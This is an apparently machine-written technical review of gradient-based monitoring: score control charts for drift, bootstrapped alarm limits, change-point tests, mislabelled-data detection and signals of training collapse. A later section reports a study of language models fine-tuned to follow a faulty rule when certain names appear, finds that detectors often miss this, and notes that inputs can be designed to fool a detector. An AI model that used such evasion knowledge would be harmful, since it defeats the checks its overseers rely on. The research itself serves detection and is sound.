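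If the bank starts to receive many more applicants of this kind, or of a kind it has rarely seen, the average stays at zero as long as the model's probabilities for them are right. The method is designed to ignore such changes, known as covariate drift, but strange inputs can still make the average vary more, which can cause false alarms.

In practice covariate drift can shift the average too, because a model of the wrong form has an average score of zero only over its training data as a whole. If an engineer fits a straight line to a curved relation, the errors cancel over the full range but not within each part of it. A shift in the inputs towards one part then moves the average, even though the relation is the same. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, where their gradient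 alarm for a simulated metal-printing process went off again long after the only change to the material. They attribute this to the nozzle, which had risen beyond the heights covered by the data from the model's last update.

A monitor that tracks the error rate can miss concept drift. Suppose the bank serves equal numbers of students and pensioners, both groups have a 10% default rate, and the model has one parameter per group. It predicts "no default" for everyone and is wrong 10% of the time. If the students' default rate rises to 15% and the pensioners' falls to 5%, the error rate is still 10%. But the average score becomes 0.025 for the students' parameter and −0.025 for the pensioners', so an alarm that tracks scores can detect the change.

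### From score vectors to a control chart

Individual score vectors are noisy, so Zhang and colleagues smooth them with an exponentially weighted average and measure how far the result lies from its reference value:

*z* = *λs* + (1 − *λ*) × previous *z*

*T*² = (*z* − *s̄*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *s̄*)

Here *s* is the newest score vector and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1, so *z* averages roughly the last 1/*λ* observations. The reference mean *s̄* and the covariance matrix Σ describe how scores behave when nothing has changed. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where scores normally vary little. A larger *T*² is more anomalous, whichever way the average has moved.

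To set up the alarm, the engineer first fits the model to past data and runs the chart on that data to check for drift. She then splits the stable data in two, refits the model to the earlier part, and computes *T*² for each observation in the later part. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, she sets the limit at the value that 0.1% of these results exceed. She also takes the reference mean from the later part, but the covariance from the earlier part, because using the later part for both the covariance and the limit would make the limit too low and cause too many false alarms.

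For a large network, the full covariance matrix, like the full Fisher information matrix, is too big to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring only some parameters, such as those of the last layer, and they add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal so that it has a usable inverse. Chen and colleagues keep only the diagonal. In their comparison on a small regression problem, this gave faster detection and fewer false alarms than the full matrix, which is hard to estimate from limited data.

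### Credit defaults before the 2008 crisis

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on data from 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. The models predicted whether a customer would default within nine months of opening an account, using ten details such as earlier credit scores and mortgage balances. About 1.8% of the customers defaulted in that time. They fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network to data from 2003 to 2005, used data from 2006 to set the limits, and monitored the period from January 2007 to August 2008.

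With the logistic regression, the score chart stayed above its limit from about March 2007, nine months before the stock market began its long fall. A chart of the classification error with the same smoothing stayed above its limit only from about January 2008. The neural network gave very similar results.

The scores also helped explain the change. Multiplying them by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix estimates how far each parameter has moved. The model's intercept had risen, so customers with the same details had become more likely to default. The weight on a credit score from an older model had fallen.

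The ten-month lead is impressive, but it comes from one company and one crisis. The error chart reduces each predicted probability to a yes or no, so a chart of the loss might have raised the alarm sooner and shortened the lead. The intercept also seems to have started rising around June 2006, in the data used to set the limit, which may have made the limit too high and delayed the alarm. The score chart outperformed existing methods in every example Zhang and colleagues simulated.

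### Setting the limit with less data

A low false-alarm rate requires a lot of held-out data. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) estimate that the original method generally needs at least 10,000 held-out observations for a rate of 0.1%. They replace the split with a bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing observations at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. Each new dataset contains about 63% of the original observations and leaves out the rest.

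Wu and Apley refit the model to each new dataset and compute score vectors for the observations that dataset left out. They draw from these scores at random to simulate many future streams without drift. The limit at each time step is the *T*² value that only 0.1% of the simulated streams exceed. Refitting accounts for uncertainty in the model, and the simulated streams account for noise in new data. They can then fit the final model to all the data.

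One correction is necessary. The left-out sets are small, so their average scores vary by chance, which makes the simulated streams vary too much and the limit too high. Once the chart has been running for a while, the simulated covariance is too large by a factor of:

(*a* + 3.72/*n*) / (*a* + 1/*n*), where *a* = *λ*/(2 − *λ*)

With *n* = 2,000 observations and *λ* = 0.01, the factor is about 1.25.

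Wu and Apley tested their limits on simulated data with these settings and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When nothing changed, the rate stayed near the target, while the original method's exceeded 6%. In a typical run with drift, half of the observations began to follow a different line at observation 201, and the alarm went off at observation 258. With a neural network that modeled two masses on springs, the original limits produced false alarms at nearly 100 times the intended rate in the less noisy setting, while the new limits kept the rate close to the target or below it. Both methods use the same *T*², so the bootstrap improves only the limit. It requires refitting the model 50 to 100 times, which took about three minutes for that small network but would take much more computation for a large one.

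A false-alarm rate of 0.1% applies to each time step, so a chart that checks 1,000 observations will exceed its limit about once on average even if nothing changes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measured this effect for a drift detector that, with its default threshold, raised at least one false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs without drift, depending on the settings. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) instead uses a test of whether the model's stated uncertainty is accurate, with a false-alarm guarantee that holds however long the monitoring lasts. Neither method uses gradients.

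### Testing for a change at an unknown time

*Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines* (Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui, 2021) presents a test for whether a model's parameters changed at some unknown point in a sequence. The test uses one model fitted to the whole sequence, so it needs no separate reference period.

Suppose the courier firm records 50 trips of 24 minutes and then, after the bridge closes, 50 trips of 40 minutes. A model that predicts one number for every trip settles on 32 minutes. It overestimates each of the first 50 trips by 8 minutes and underestimates each of the last 50 by 8, so its errors add up to zero over all 100 trips. But the errors after trip 50 add up to 400 minutes, which reveals the change.

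Liu and colleagues' linear test adds up the scores after each possible change point, scales each total by its expected variation, and takes the largest result. Because the largest of many results can be high by chance, the threshold has to be stricter than for a single point. Their scan test searches small groups of parameters to find changes that affect only a few of them. A combined version, auto-test, raises an alarm if either test does.

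One experiment ran the tests on subtitles from two seasons each of four television series, two "polite" and two "rude". Each sample joined a pair of seasons, and the tests checked whether the language changed between them. The linear test detected all 32 switches between polite and rude series, but it also raised an alarm on 27 of the 32 pairs without a switch. The scan test also detected every switch and raised only 11 false alarms.

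Many of those false alarms may have reflected real statistical differences, because two series can differ in topic as well as rudeness. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains the linear test's high false-alarm rate. A gradient alarm that detects a real change is still useless to someone looking for a different change.

### A single spike and a lasting shift

An alarm on single gradients and an alarm on their average detect different things. Suppose a model has one parameter, and on ordinary inputs its gradients follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Both alarms have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the average uses *λ* = 0.01. Each alarm then goes off when its signal is more than 3.29 standard deviations from zero. The standard deviation is 1 for a single gradient but only 0.07 for the average.

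| What happens | Alarm on single gradients | Alarm on the average |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient of size 10 | Goes off at once | Stays silent |
| Every gradient shifts by 0.5 | Goes off for 0.27% of inputs | Goes off after about 60 inputs |
| Gradients vary twice as much around zero | Goes off for 10% of inputs | Exceeds its limit 10% of the time |

The gradient of size 10 moves the average by only 0.1, or 1.4 of its standard deviations. A single gradient sets off the alarm on the average only if it is larger than about 23. An engineer looking for one strange input, such as a faulty sensor reading, therefore needs the alarm on single gradients. The alarm on the average easily detects a small lasting shift, such as new traffic lights that make every trip slightly longer, but the alarm on single gradients is almost useless for this. Neither alarm catches an unusual input whose gradient looks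 ordinary.

The last row of the table shows that covariate drift can trigger the chart even if the model is perfect. In the courier's simplest model, the gradient is the error multiplied by the distance, so when trips change from 1 km to 2 km, the gradient's spread doubles but its average stays at zero. *T*² squares the deviation, so it rises whether the gradient's average has shifted or only its spread has grown. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend also charting individual parameters, which makes it easier for an engineer to see which has happened.

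A small *λ* is better for detecting small, lasting shifts, and a larger one for large, sudden changes. With *λ* = 1, the chart does no smoothing, and each alarm depends on a single gradient.

### Waiting for the true label

The zero-average result depends on true outcomes, which can arrive late. In the credit data, a customer who did not default entered the chart nine months after opening the account. Some of the evidence behind the March 2007 alarm therefore came from accounts opened in mid-2006.

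*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector that compared predictions with outcomes gave an alert soon after the decline began if labels were instant, and several steps late if they took a week. With realistic delays of months to years, it gave no alert before the simulation ended. Monitors that needed no labels gave no reliable signal either.

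An engineer can't avoid the wait for true labels by using the model's own predictions as labels. If she draws a label from the model's probabilities, the average score is zero by construction, even if the model has become badly wrong. Using the most likely label doesn't help either, because the gradient then contains no information about the true label.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, note that much research on concept drift assumes true labels are available immediately, and they propose control charts that need none. These charts can't detect a change that leaves inputs and predictions looking the same, such as the closed bridge. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) combines label-free monitors with a small random sample of delayed labels, which gives an upper bound on the model's current risk.

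Forecasting models have an easier task, because the next observation is the label. Chen and colleagues' models predict many steps ahead, but their alarm uses only the prediction for the next step, so it doesn't have to wait for later observations.

### Fixed and moving baselines

These charts are designed for a fixed model. If the model keeps learning, it follows the drift, and its average gradient moves back towards zero. Suppose a courier's model predicts the same delivery time for every trip, and each trip moves that prediction a tenth of the way to the actual time. If traffic makes each trip 0.01 minutes longer than the last, the prediction settles about 0.1 minutes behind. After 1,000 trips, a frozen copy of the original model would be wrong by ten minutes, but the learning model's average gradient would still have a size of only 0.1.

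A fixed baseline reveals slow drift that a learning model hides by adapting to it, but the alarm continues after the model has adapted. A moving baseline measures change since the last update, but the engineer has to estimate a new mean, covariance and limit each time the model changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model stays fixed until the chart detects drift and only then adapts.

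Chen and colleagues built such a system for digital twins, models that track a physical machine while it runs. After an alarm, the system collects new data and fine-tunes a copy of the model. The copy replaces the live model only if it predicts further new data significantly better. The alarm uses gradients for an extra output layer that the system never updates, so these are still probe gradients.

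In Chen and colleagues' first simulation, the machine's behavior changed at step 200 and the alarm went off at step 207. The system replaced the model at step 356, but it then needed 200 steps to estimate the new mean and covariance and 500 more to set the alarm limit, so monitoring resumed only at step 1,056. After another change at step 1,500, the same process lasted until step 2,363. The alarm was unavailable for about 57% of the 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues assume that drift is infrequent. The design depends on this assumption because a change during recalibration would be absorbed into the new baseline.

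The fine-tuning method also affected the alarm. Chen and colleagues repeated the simulation 30 times for each method. When the system trained only small add-on matrices, the recalibrated alarm caught the second change in every run and raised false alarms in three. When the system fine-tuned the whole network, the alarm missed the second change in nine runs and raised false alarms in seven. Fine-tuning only the last layer led to false alarms in 23 runs. Chen and colleagues suspect that some methods overfit the new data or fit them poorly, which makes the gradients more variable, but they have not tested this.

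### What happens when unusual inputs are rare

If unusual inputs are rare, an alarm on single inputs can also be wrong most of the time. On ImageNet, GradNorm had an FPR95 of about 55%, so it caught about 45% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a detector with these rates checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unusual. It catches 45 unusual inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary ones, which is 4,995. Only 45 of the 5,040 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours.

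Even a detector that found all 100 unusual inputs at the same false-alarm rate would raise 5,095 alarms, of which only about 2% would be right. A detector that caught 45 would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, less than a hundredth of the original rate, for half of its alarms to be right. A stricter threshold would lower the rate but miss more unusual inputs, and FPR95 does not show how many.

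The share of alarms that are right depends on how common unusual inputs are. If they made up 10% of the stream, half of the original detector's alarms would be right. Even when unusual inputs are rare, the detector can save work for someone who would otherwise check inputs at random. With 100 unusual inputs in 100,000, a reviewer who checks only the flagged inputs finds one in every 112, instead of one in every 1,000.

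## When ordinary inputs cause spikes and unusual inputs do not

A gradient alarm can miss unusual inputs or go off for ordinary ones. When unusual inputs are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. Much of the evidence on these errors comes from research on other questions, such as which training images are unnecessary or why training runs collapse.

### Hard and mislabelled examples

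Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) ranked training images by gradient size in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. Their GraNd score is the L2 norm of an image's gradient, computed with its dataset label and averaged over ten training runs. They showed that removing an image from a batch changes how fast the loss falls on any other image by at most a constant times the removed image's gradient norm. Images with small gradients therefore have little influence at that step. After a few epochs, GraNd is close to a simpler score, the L2 norm of the output error *p* − *t*. Using the simpler score, they discarded half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

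The images with the highest scores tended to be atypical members of their class, pictures with odd angles or backgrounds, and pictures with wrong labels. When Paul and colleagues trained a network on only 40% of CIFAR-10, it performed best if they left out the 500 or so highest-scoring images. When 10% of the labels were random, it performed best if they left out even more.

All these images belong to the training data, so an alarm for out-of-distribution inputs should ignore them. A banana photographed end-on may cause a spike when the customer enters the correct label, even though bananas are ordinary inputs. The ranking also depended on averaging over several networks, because gradient norms from a single network early in training did not identify the important images. A deployed system usually has only one network.

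The first version of the paper reported that GraNd worked even on untrained networks. In *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, Kirsch (2023) could not reproduce this result and found a software bug that loaded a trained network instead of an untrained one. The results for scores computed later in training did reproduce. Before training, GraNd mostly tracked the L2 norm of the input. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so its output error has an L2 norm of √(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²), or about 0.95, for every image. In a one-layer network, the gradient norm is therefore about 0.95 times the input norm, so bright images give larger gradients than dim ones regardless of what they show.

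In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested how well 13 scores, including GraNd, find different kinds of difficult example. They changed labels, added noise, swapped in images from an unrelated dataset and shifted objects partly out of the picture. GraNd did fairly well when few examples were difficult, but when many were, it did worse than simpler scores based on the network's confidence during training. None of the scores shows which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. This limits their use as alarms, because a wrong label needs correcting and an image from another source needs investigating, while a rare but valid image should stay in the data.

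A second signal can help separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that prediction entropy could not reliably distinguish mislabelled pictures of skin lesions from correctly labelled ones that were hard to learn, but that another statistic, alignment, showed different patterns for the two groups.

### Wrong labels that the network has memorised

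*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes how the gradients of correctly labelled images shrink during training as the network fits them. Mislabelled images then dominate the updates until the network memorises their labels. After that, their gradients shrink too, so an alarm based on gradient size can stop flagging them even though their labels are still wrong.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured probe gradients on frozen classifiers. In one version of CIFAR-10, human annotators had given 40% of the images a wrong label, and after 40 epochs of training the network predicted 99% of those wrong labels. Mislabelled images still tended to have larger gradients, but the gradient norm separated them from correctly labelled ones with an AUROC of only 74.8%.

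Li and colleagues did much better by combining a comparison within each class with a check of the label:

1. Take the absolute value of every gradient entry in the network's last four blocks, and divide by their sum. The result is a pattern that shows where the network would change but not by how much.
2. Average the patterns of all images with the same label.
3. For each image, find the other class whose average pattern is most similar to the image's own.
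4. Compute the image's gradient again with that class as the label, and flag the image if the new label fits better than the old one.

The fit of a label is the pattern's cosine similarity to that class's average, minus its highest similarity to any other class's average.

The method works because the activations in a gradient depend mainly on the picture, while the error signal depends on the label. If a customer enters "banana" for an aubergine, the gradient combines aubergine activations with a banana error signal and matches neither class well. If the customer enters "aubergine", both parts match that class. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong labels from right ones.

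| Score | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 98.0% | 75.7% |
| Label check with raw gradient sizes | 97.4% | 78.4% |
| Label check with normalised patterns | 99.2% | 96.5% |

Cosine similarity already ignores the size of an image's own gradient, so the normalisation in step 1 probably helps by keeping a few images with large gradients from dominating the class averages. After 40 epochs, the label check found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the images it flagged were mislabelled.

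Gradients from earlier layers may also contain useful information. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, the same check had an average AUROC of 65.4% after training when it used only the final features and output probabilities, compared with 95.8% when it used gradients from four blocks. The benefit may come partly from using more layers, because the comparison does not include a detector that uses the activations of those blocks without gradients.

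The label check was less accurate on text, where its average AUROC was 72.3%, compared with 55.7% for the gradient norm. Li and colleagues did not test it on unfamiliar inputs. It could in principle help with them, because a large gradient that no other label explains is more likely to come from an unusual input than from a typing error.

### Unpredictable words

In text, a large gradient may only mean that the next word was hard to guess. *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied this by fine-tuning language models on streams of 1,170 to 3,001 articles or paragraphs, then asking the models questions about their content. Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam barely improved the answers.

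They suspected that unpredictable words were masking the effect of new facts, and gave the example "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Next". An out-of-date model may already give "Rishi" a fairly high probability, because Sunak was a well-known politician before he took office. But almost any word could begin the following sentence, so "Next" gets a low probability. If the two probabilities are 20% and 0.5%, the losses are 1.6 and 5.3. An alarm could then go off at the start of an ordinary sentence and miss the change of prime minister.

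Hu and colleagues' remedy, CaMeLS, uses a small second model to give each word a weight that multiplies its loss. To train this weighting model, they update a small language model once on a weighted document, test whether it can answer a question about the document, and adjust the weights to improve the answer. About 80% of the weights were below 1 and nearly 20% were above 200, and high weights were most common for names and numbers. Updates with these weights improved the answers on all three collections of text, even for a language model 30 times the size of the one used in training.

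The weights had to depend on context. When every word received a typical weight for its part of speech, the updates did little or no better than ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that comparing each noun's gradient only with those of other nouns would not be enough to prevent false alarms.

The experiment measured question answering rather than the detection of unusual inputs, and a word can be informative without being unusual. The weighting model also needs documents paired with questions and answers, which an engineer may not have for a live stream.

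### Unstable training

A gradient can also grow because training is failing. In *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reproduced two failures in which the loss suddenly shot up, neither of which required unusual inputs. In one, a small Qwen model trained stably on ordinary web text at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.005 the loss exploded around step 647. In the other, low-precision arithmetic made a GPT-2 model fail around step 11,000.

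Qiu and colleagues call gradient norms and similar measures "lagging and ambiguous" predictors of such failures. Normal values differ between models and between layers, and a rising norm may mean only that the network is learning useful features. Comparing each layer only with its own past, as Dauncey and colleagues did with generative models, removes the differences between layers but doesn't distinguish useful learning from failure.

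Qiu and colleagues propose spectral alignment as a second signal. Each weight matrix amplifies one input direction more than any other, and spectral alignment is the cosine similarity between a layer's input and that direction. In a healthy layer, the similarity is positive for some inputs and negative for others, but before a failure it has the same sign for nearly all of them. Updates then strengthen the matrix in the direction it already amplifies most, which enlarges the activations and therefore the gradients.

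In the GPT-2 run, the researchers examined the alignment around step 6,600, while the matrix's largest amplification became clearly abnormal only around step 8,000. They report that alignment gives an earlier and clearer warning than conventional measures. However, they tested only two small models. They also cite other work in which the gradient norm grew suddenly before the loss did, so the gradient norm can give some warning too.

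Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, found a different early signal in a 30-billion-parameter language model that was learning to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. One program generates the model's answers and another computes the gradients, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities for the same token:

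ratio = probability in the gradient program / probability in the answer program

The discrepancy is the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a training step. It would be zero if the two programs agreed exactly.

Dong and colleagues deliberately destabilised training by changing the weight of improbable tokens. The discrepancy rose noticeably while the gradient norm still looked normal. The norm became abnormal only when training collapsed. They also found that once training was unstable, returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the batches of data did not prevent collapse. So an engineer who blamed the latest batch for the gradient spike would probably be wrong.

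They show the order of events in plots and do not compare alarms with fixed thresholds, so it is unclear how much extra warning the discrepancy would give in practice. Neither team tested whether its signal can distinguish instability from an unusual input.

### Confident predictions far from the training data

Misses occur when the network is confidently wrong and no true label arrives, as with the supermarket scale and the banana under purple light. For many networks there is a mathematical reason to expect such confidence on extreme inputs. A ReLU network replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its logits are linear functions of the input within each of many regions. If an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then has the form:

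*z*ₖ = *a*ₖ + α*b*ₖ

The lead of the class with the largest *b*ₖ keeps growing, so its probability approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition, this happens for almost every starting input.

Suppose a two-class ReLU network has no biases, so multiplying an input by five also multiplies its features and logits by five. For an ordinary input, the feature norm is 5 and the logits differ by 2. The L1 norm of the last-layer gradient changes as follows:

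| Input | Higher probability | Gradient norm, predicted label | Gradient norm, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Five times as large | 99.995% | 0.002 | 25 |

An alarm for large gradients misses the extreme input when the target is the predicted label. GradNorm, which uses the uniform target, also misses it because it classifies inputs with large gradients as familiar. If the true label arrives and the prediction was wrong, the gradient norm is 50 and the error is obvious.

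The proof concerns inputs that can grow indefinitely, such as a payment amount or a faulty sensor reading, whereas the pixel values of a photograph have a maximum. It is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions drift towards a constant, because the proof describes what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, while they measured networks on datasets at limited distances from the training data. An engineer would have to check which pattern applies to the inputs she expects.

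As a remedy, Hein and colleagues trained the network to be less confident on noise images. This reduced confidence on many unfamiliar images, but the proof still applies to the trained ReLU network. Another option is to flag unusually small gradients as well as unusually large ones. Dauncey and colleagues did this, but they tested it on generative models rather than confident classifiers.

### Harmful inputs that look ordinary

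A fraudulent payment request can use the same words as a genuine one. A language model's loss measures how predictable the words are, so the fraudulent request may not cause a gradient spike.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied a harmless version of this problem. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama and Mistral, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to easy prompts with names from the first group, then tested them on harder prompts with new names from both groups.

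The detectors used either the models' activations or gradient-based estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Johnston and colleagues also tried gradient norms for individual attention heads, but their main results do not list these separately. The study therefore shows how hard such inputs are to detect in general, but not how often a gradient norm misses them.

For Llama, the average AUROC across detectors was 93.2% on addition problems but only 52.8% on judging the sentiment of a text and 49.4% on questions about city populations, although the model had learned the faulty rule for all three tasks. The population result is partly an artefact, because "true" was the correct answer to every prompt used to fit the detectors and to none of the test prompts with names from the first group. The sentiment data had no such extreme imbalance, so the sentiment result is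 better evidence that the detectors failed.

A simple combination of the activation-based and gradient-based detectors did not improve the results, but a better one might, because the two sometimes disagreed in a useful way. When Mistral judged whether one sentence followed from another, an activation-based detector had an AUROC of 51.3%, while one that applied the same scoring rule to the gradient-based estimates reached 95.7%.

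Someone who knows how a detector computes its score can also design an input whose score looks normal.

### Slow change

Many small updates can change a network a great deal without any single one standing out. Suppose a system makes 10,000 updates, each with an L2 norm of 0.001. A log of these norms would look the same whatever direction each update took. If the directions are unrelated, the updates mostly cancel, and the parameters end up about 0.1 from where they started. If the directions are all the same, the parameters end up 10 away.

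Experiments by Dong and colleagues show a similar difference between random and systematic changes. Randomly varying the weights of individual tokens, with a standard deviation of 20%, did not make the discrepancy grow abnormally. But consistently raising the weight of improbable tokens by 20% did, and the effect built up over many steps.

The tested remedies measure accumulated change. The discrepancy between the two programs revealed the build-up before the gradient norm did, but it can be measured only in systems that use separate programs to generate and to learn. An engineer can detect changes in the data with the charts of Zhang and colleagues, as long as she computes the gradients on a frozen copy of the model.

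### Conditions, gradients and likely errors

The table lists what a monitor of gradient size would probably record in each case. The increases and decreases are tendencies that an engineer has to check on her own network, because unusual movements in the Argoverse driving data often gave smaller gradients than familiar ones.

| Condition | Expected gradient | Likely error | Remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
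| Hard input with the correct label | Large | False alarm | A second signal, such as alignment alongside entropy |
| Wrong label, not yet memorised | Large | False alarm | Class comparison with a label check |
| Wrong label, memorised | Small | Missed labelling mistake | Class comparison with a label check |
| Unpredictable word | Large | False alarm | Weights that depend on context, tested for learning but not for detection |
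| Unstable training | Large, sometimes only at a late stage | False alarm about the inputs, late warning about training | Spectral alignment, or the discrepancy between programs |
| Confident error far from the training data, no true label | Tiny with the predicted label, large with a uniform target | Miss | Training for low confidence on noise images |
| Harmful input that looks ordinary | Often normal | Miss | Simple combination of two detectors, which did not help |
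| Slow change | Normal at each step | Miss | Averages against a fixed baseline, or the discrepancy between programs |
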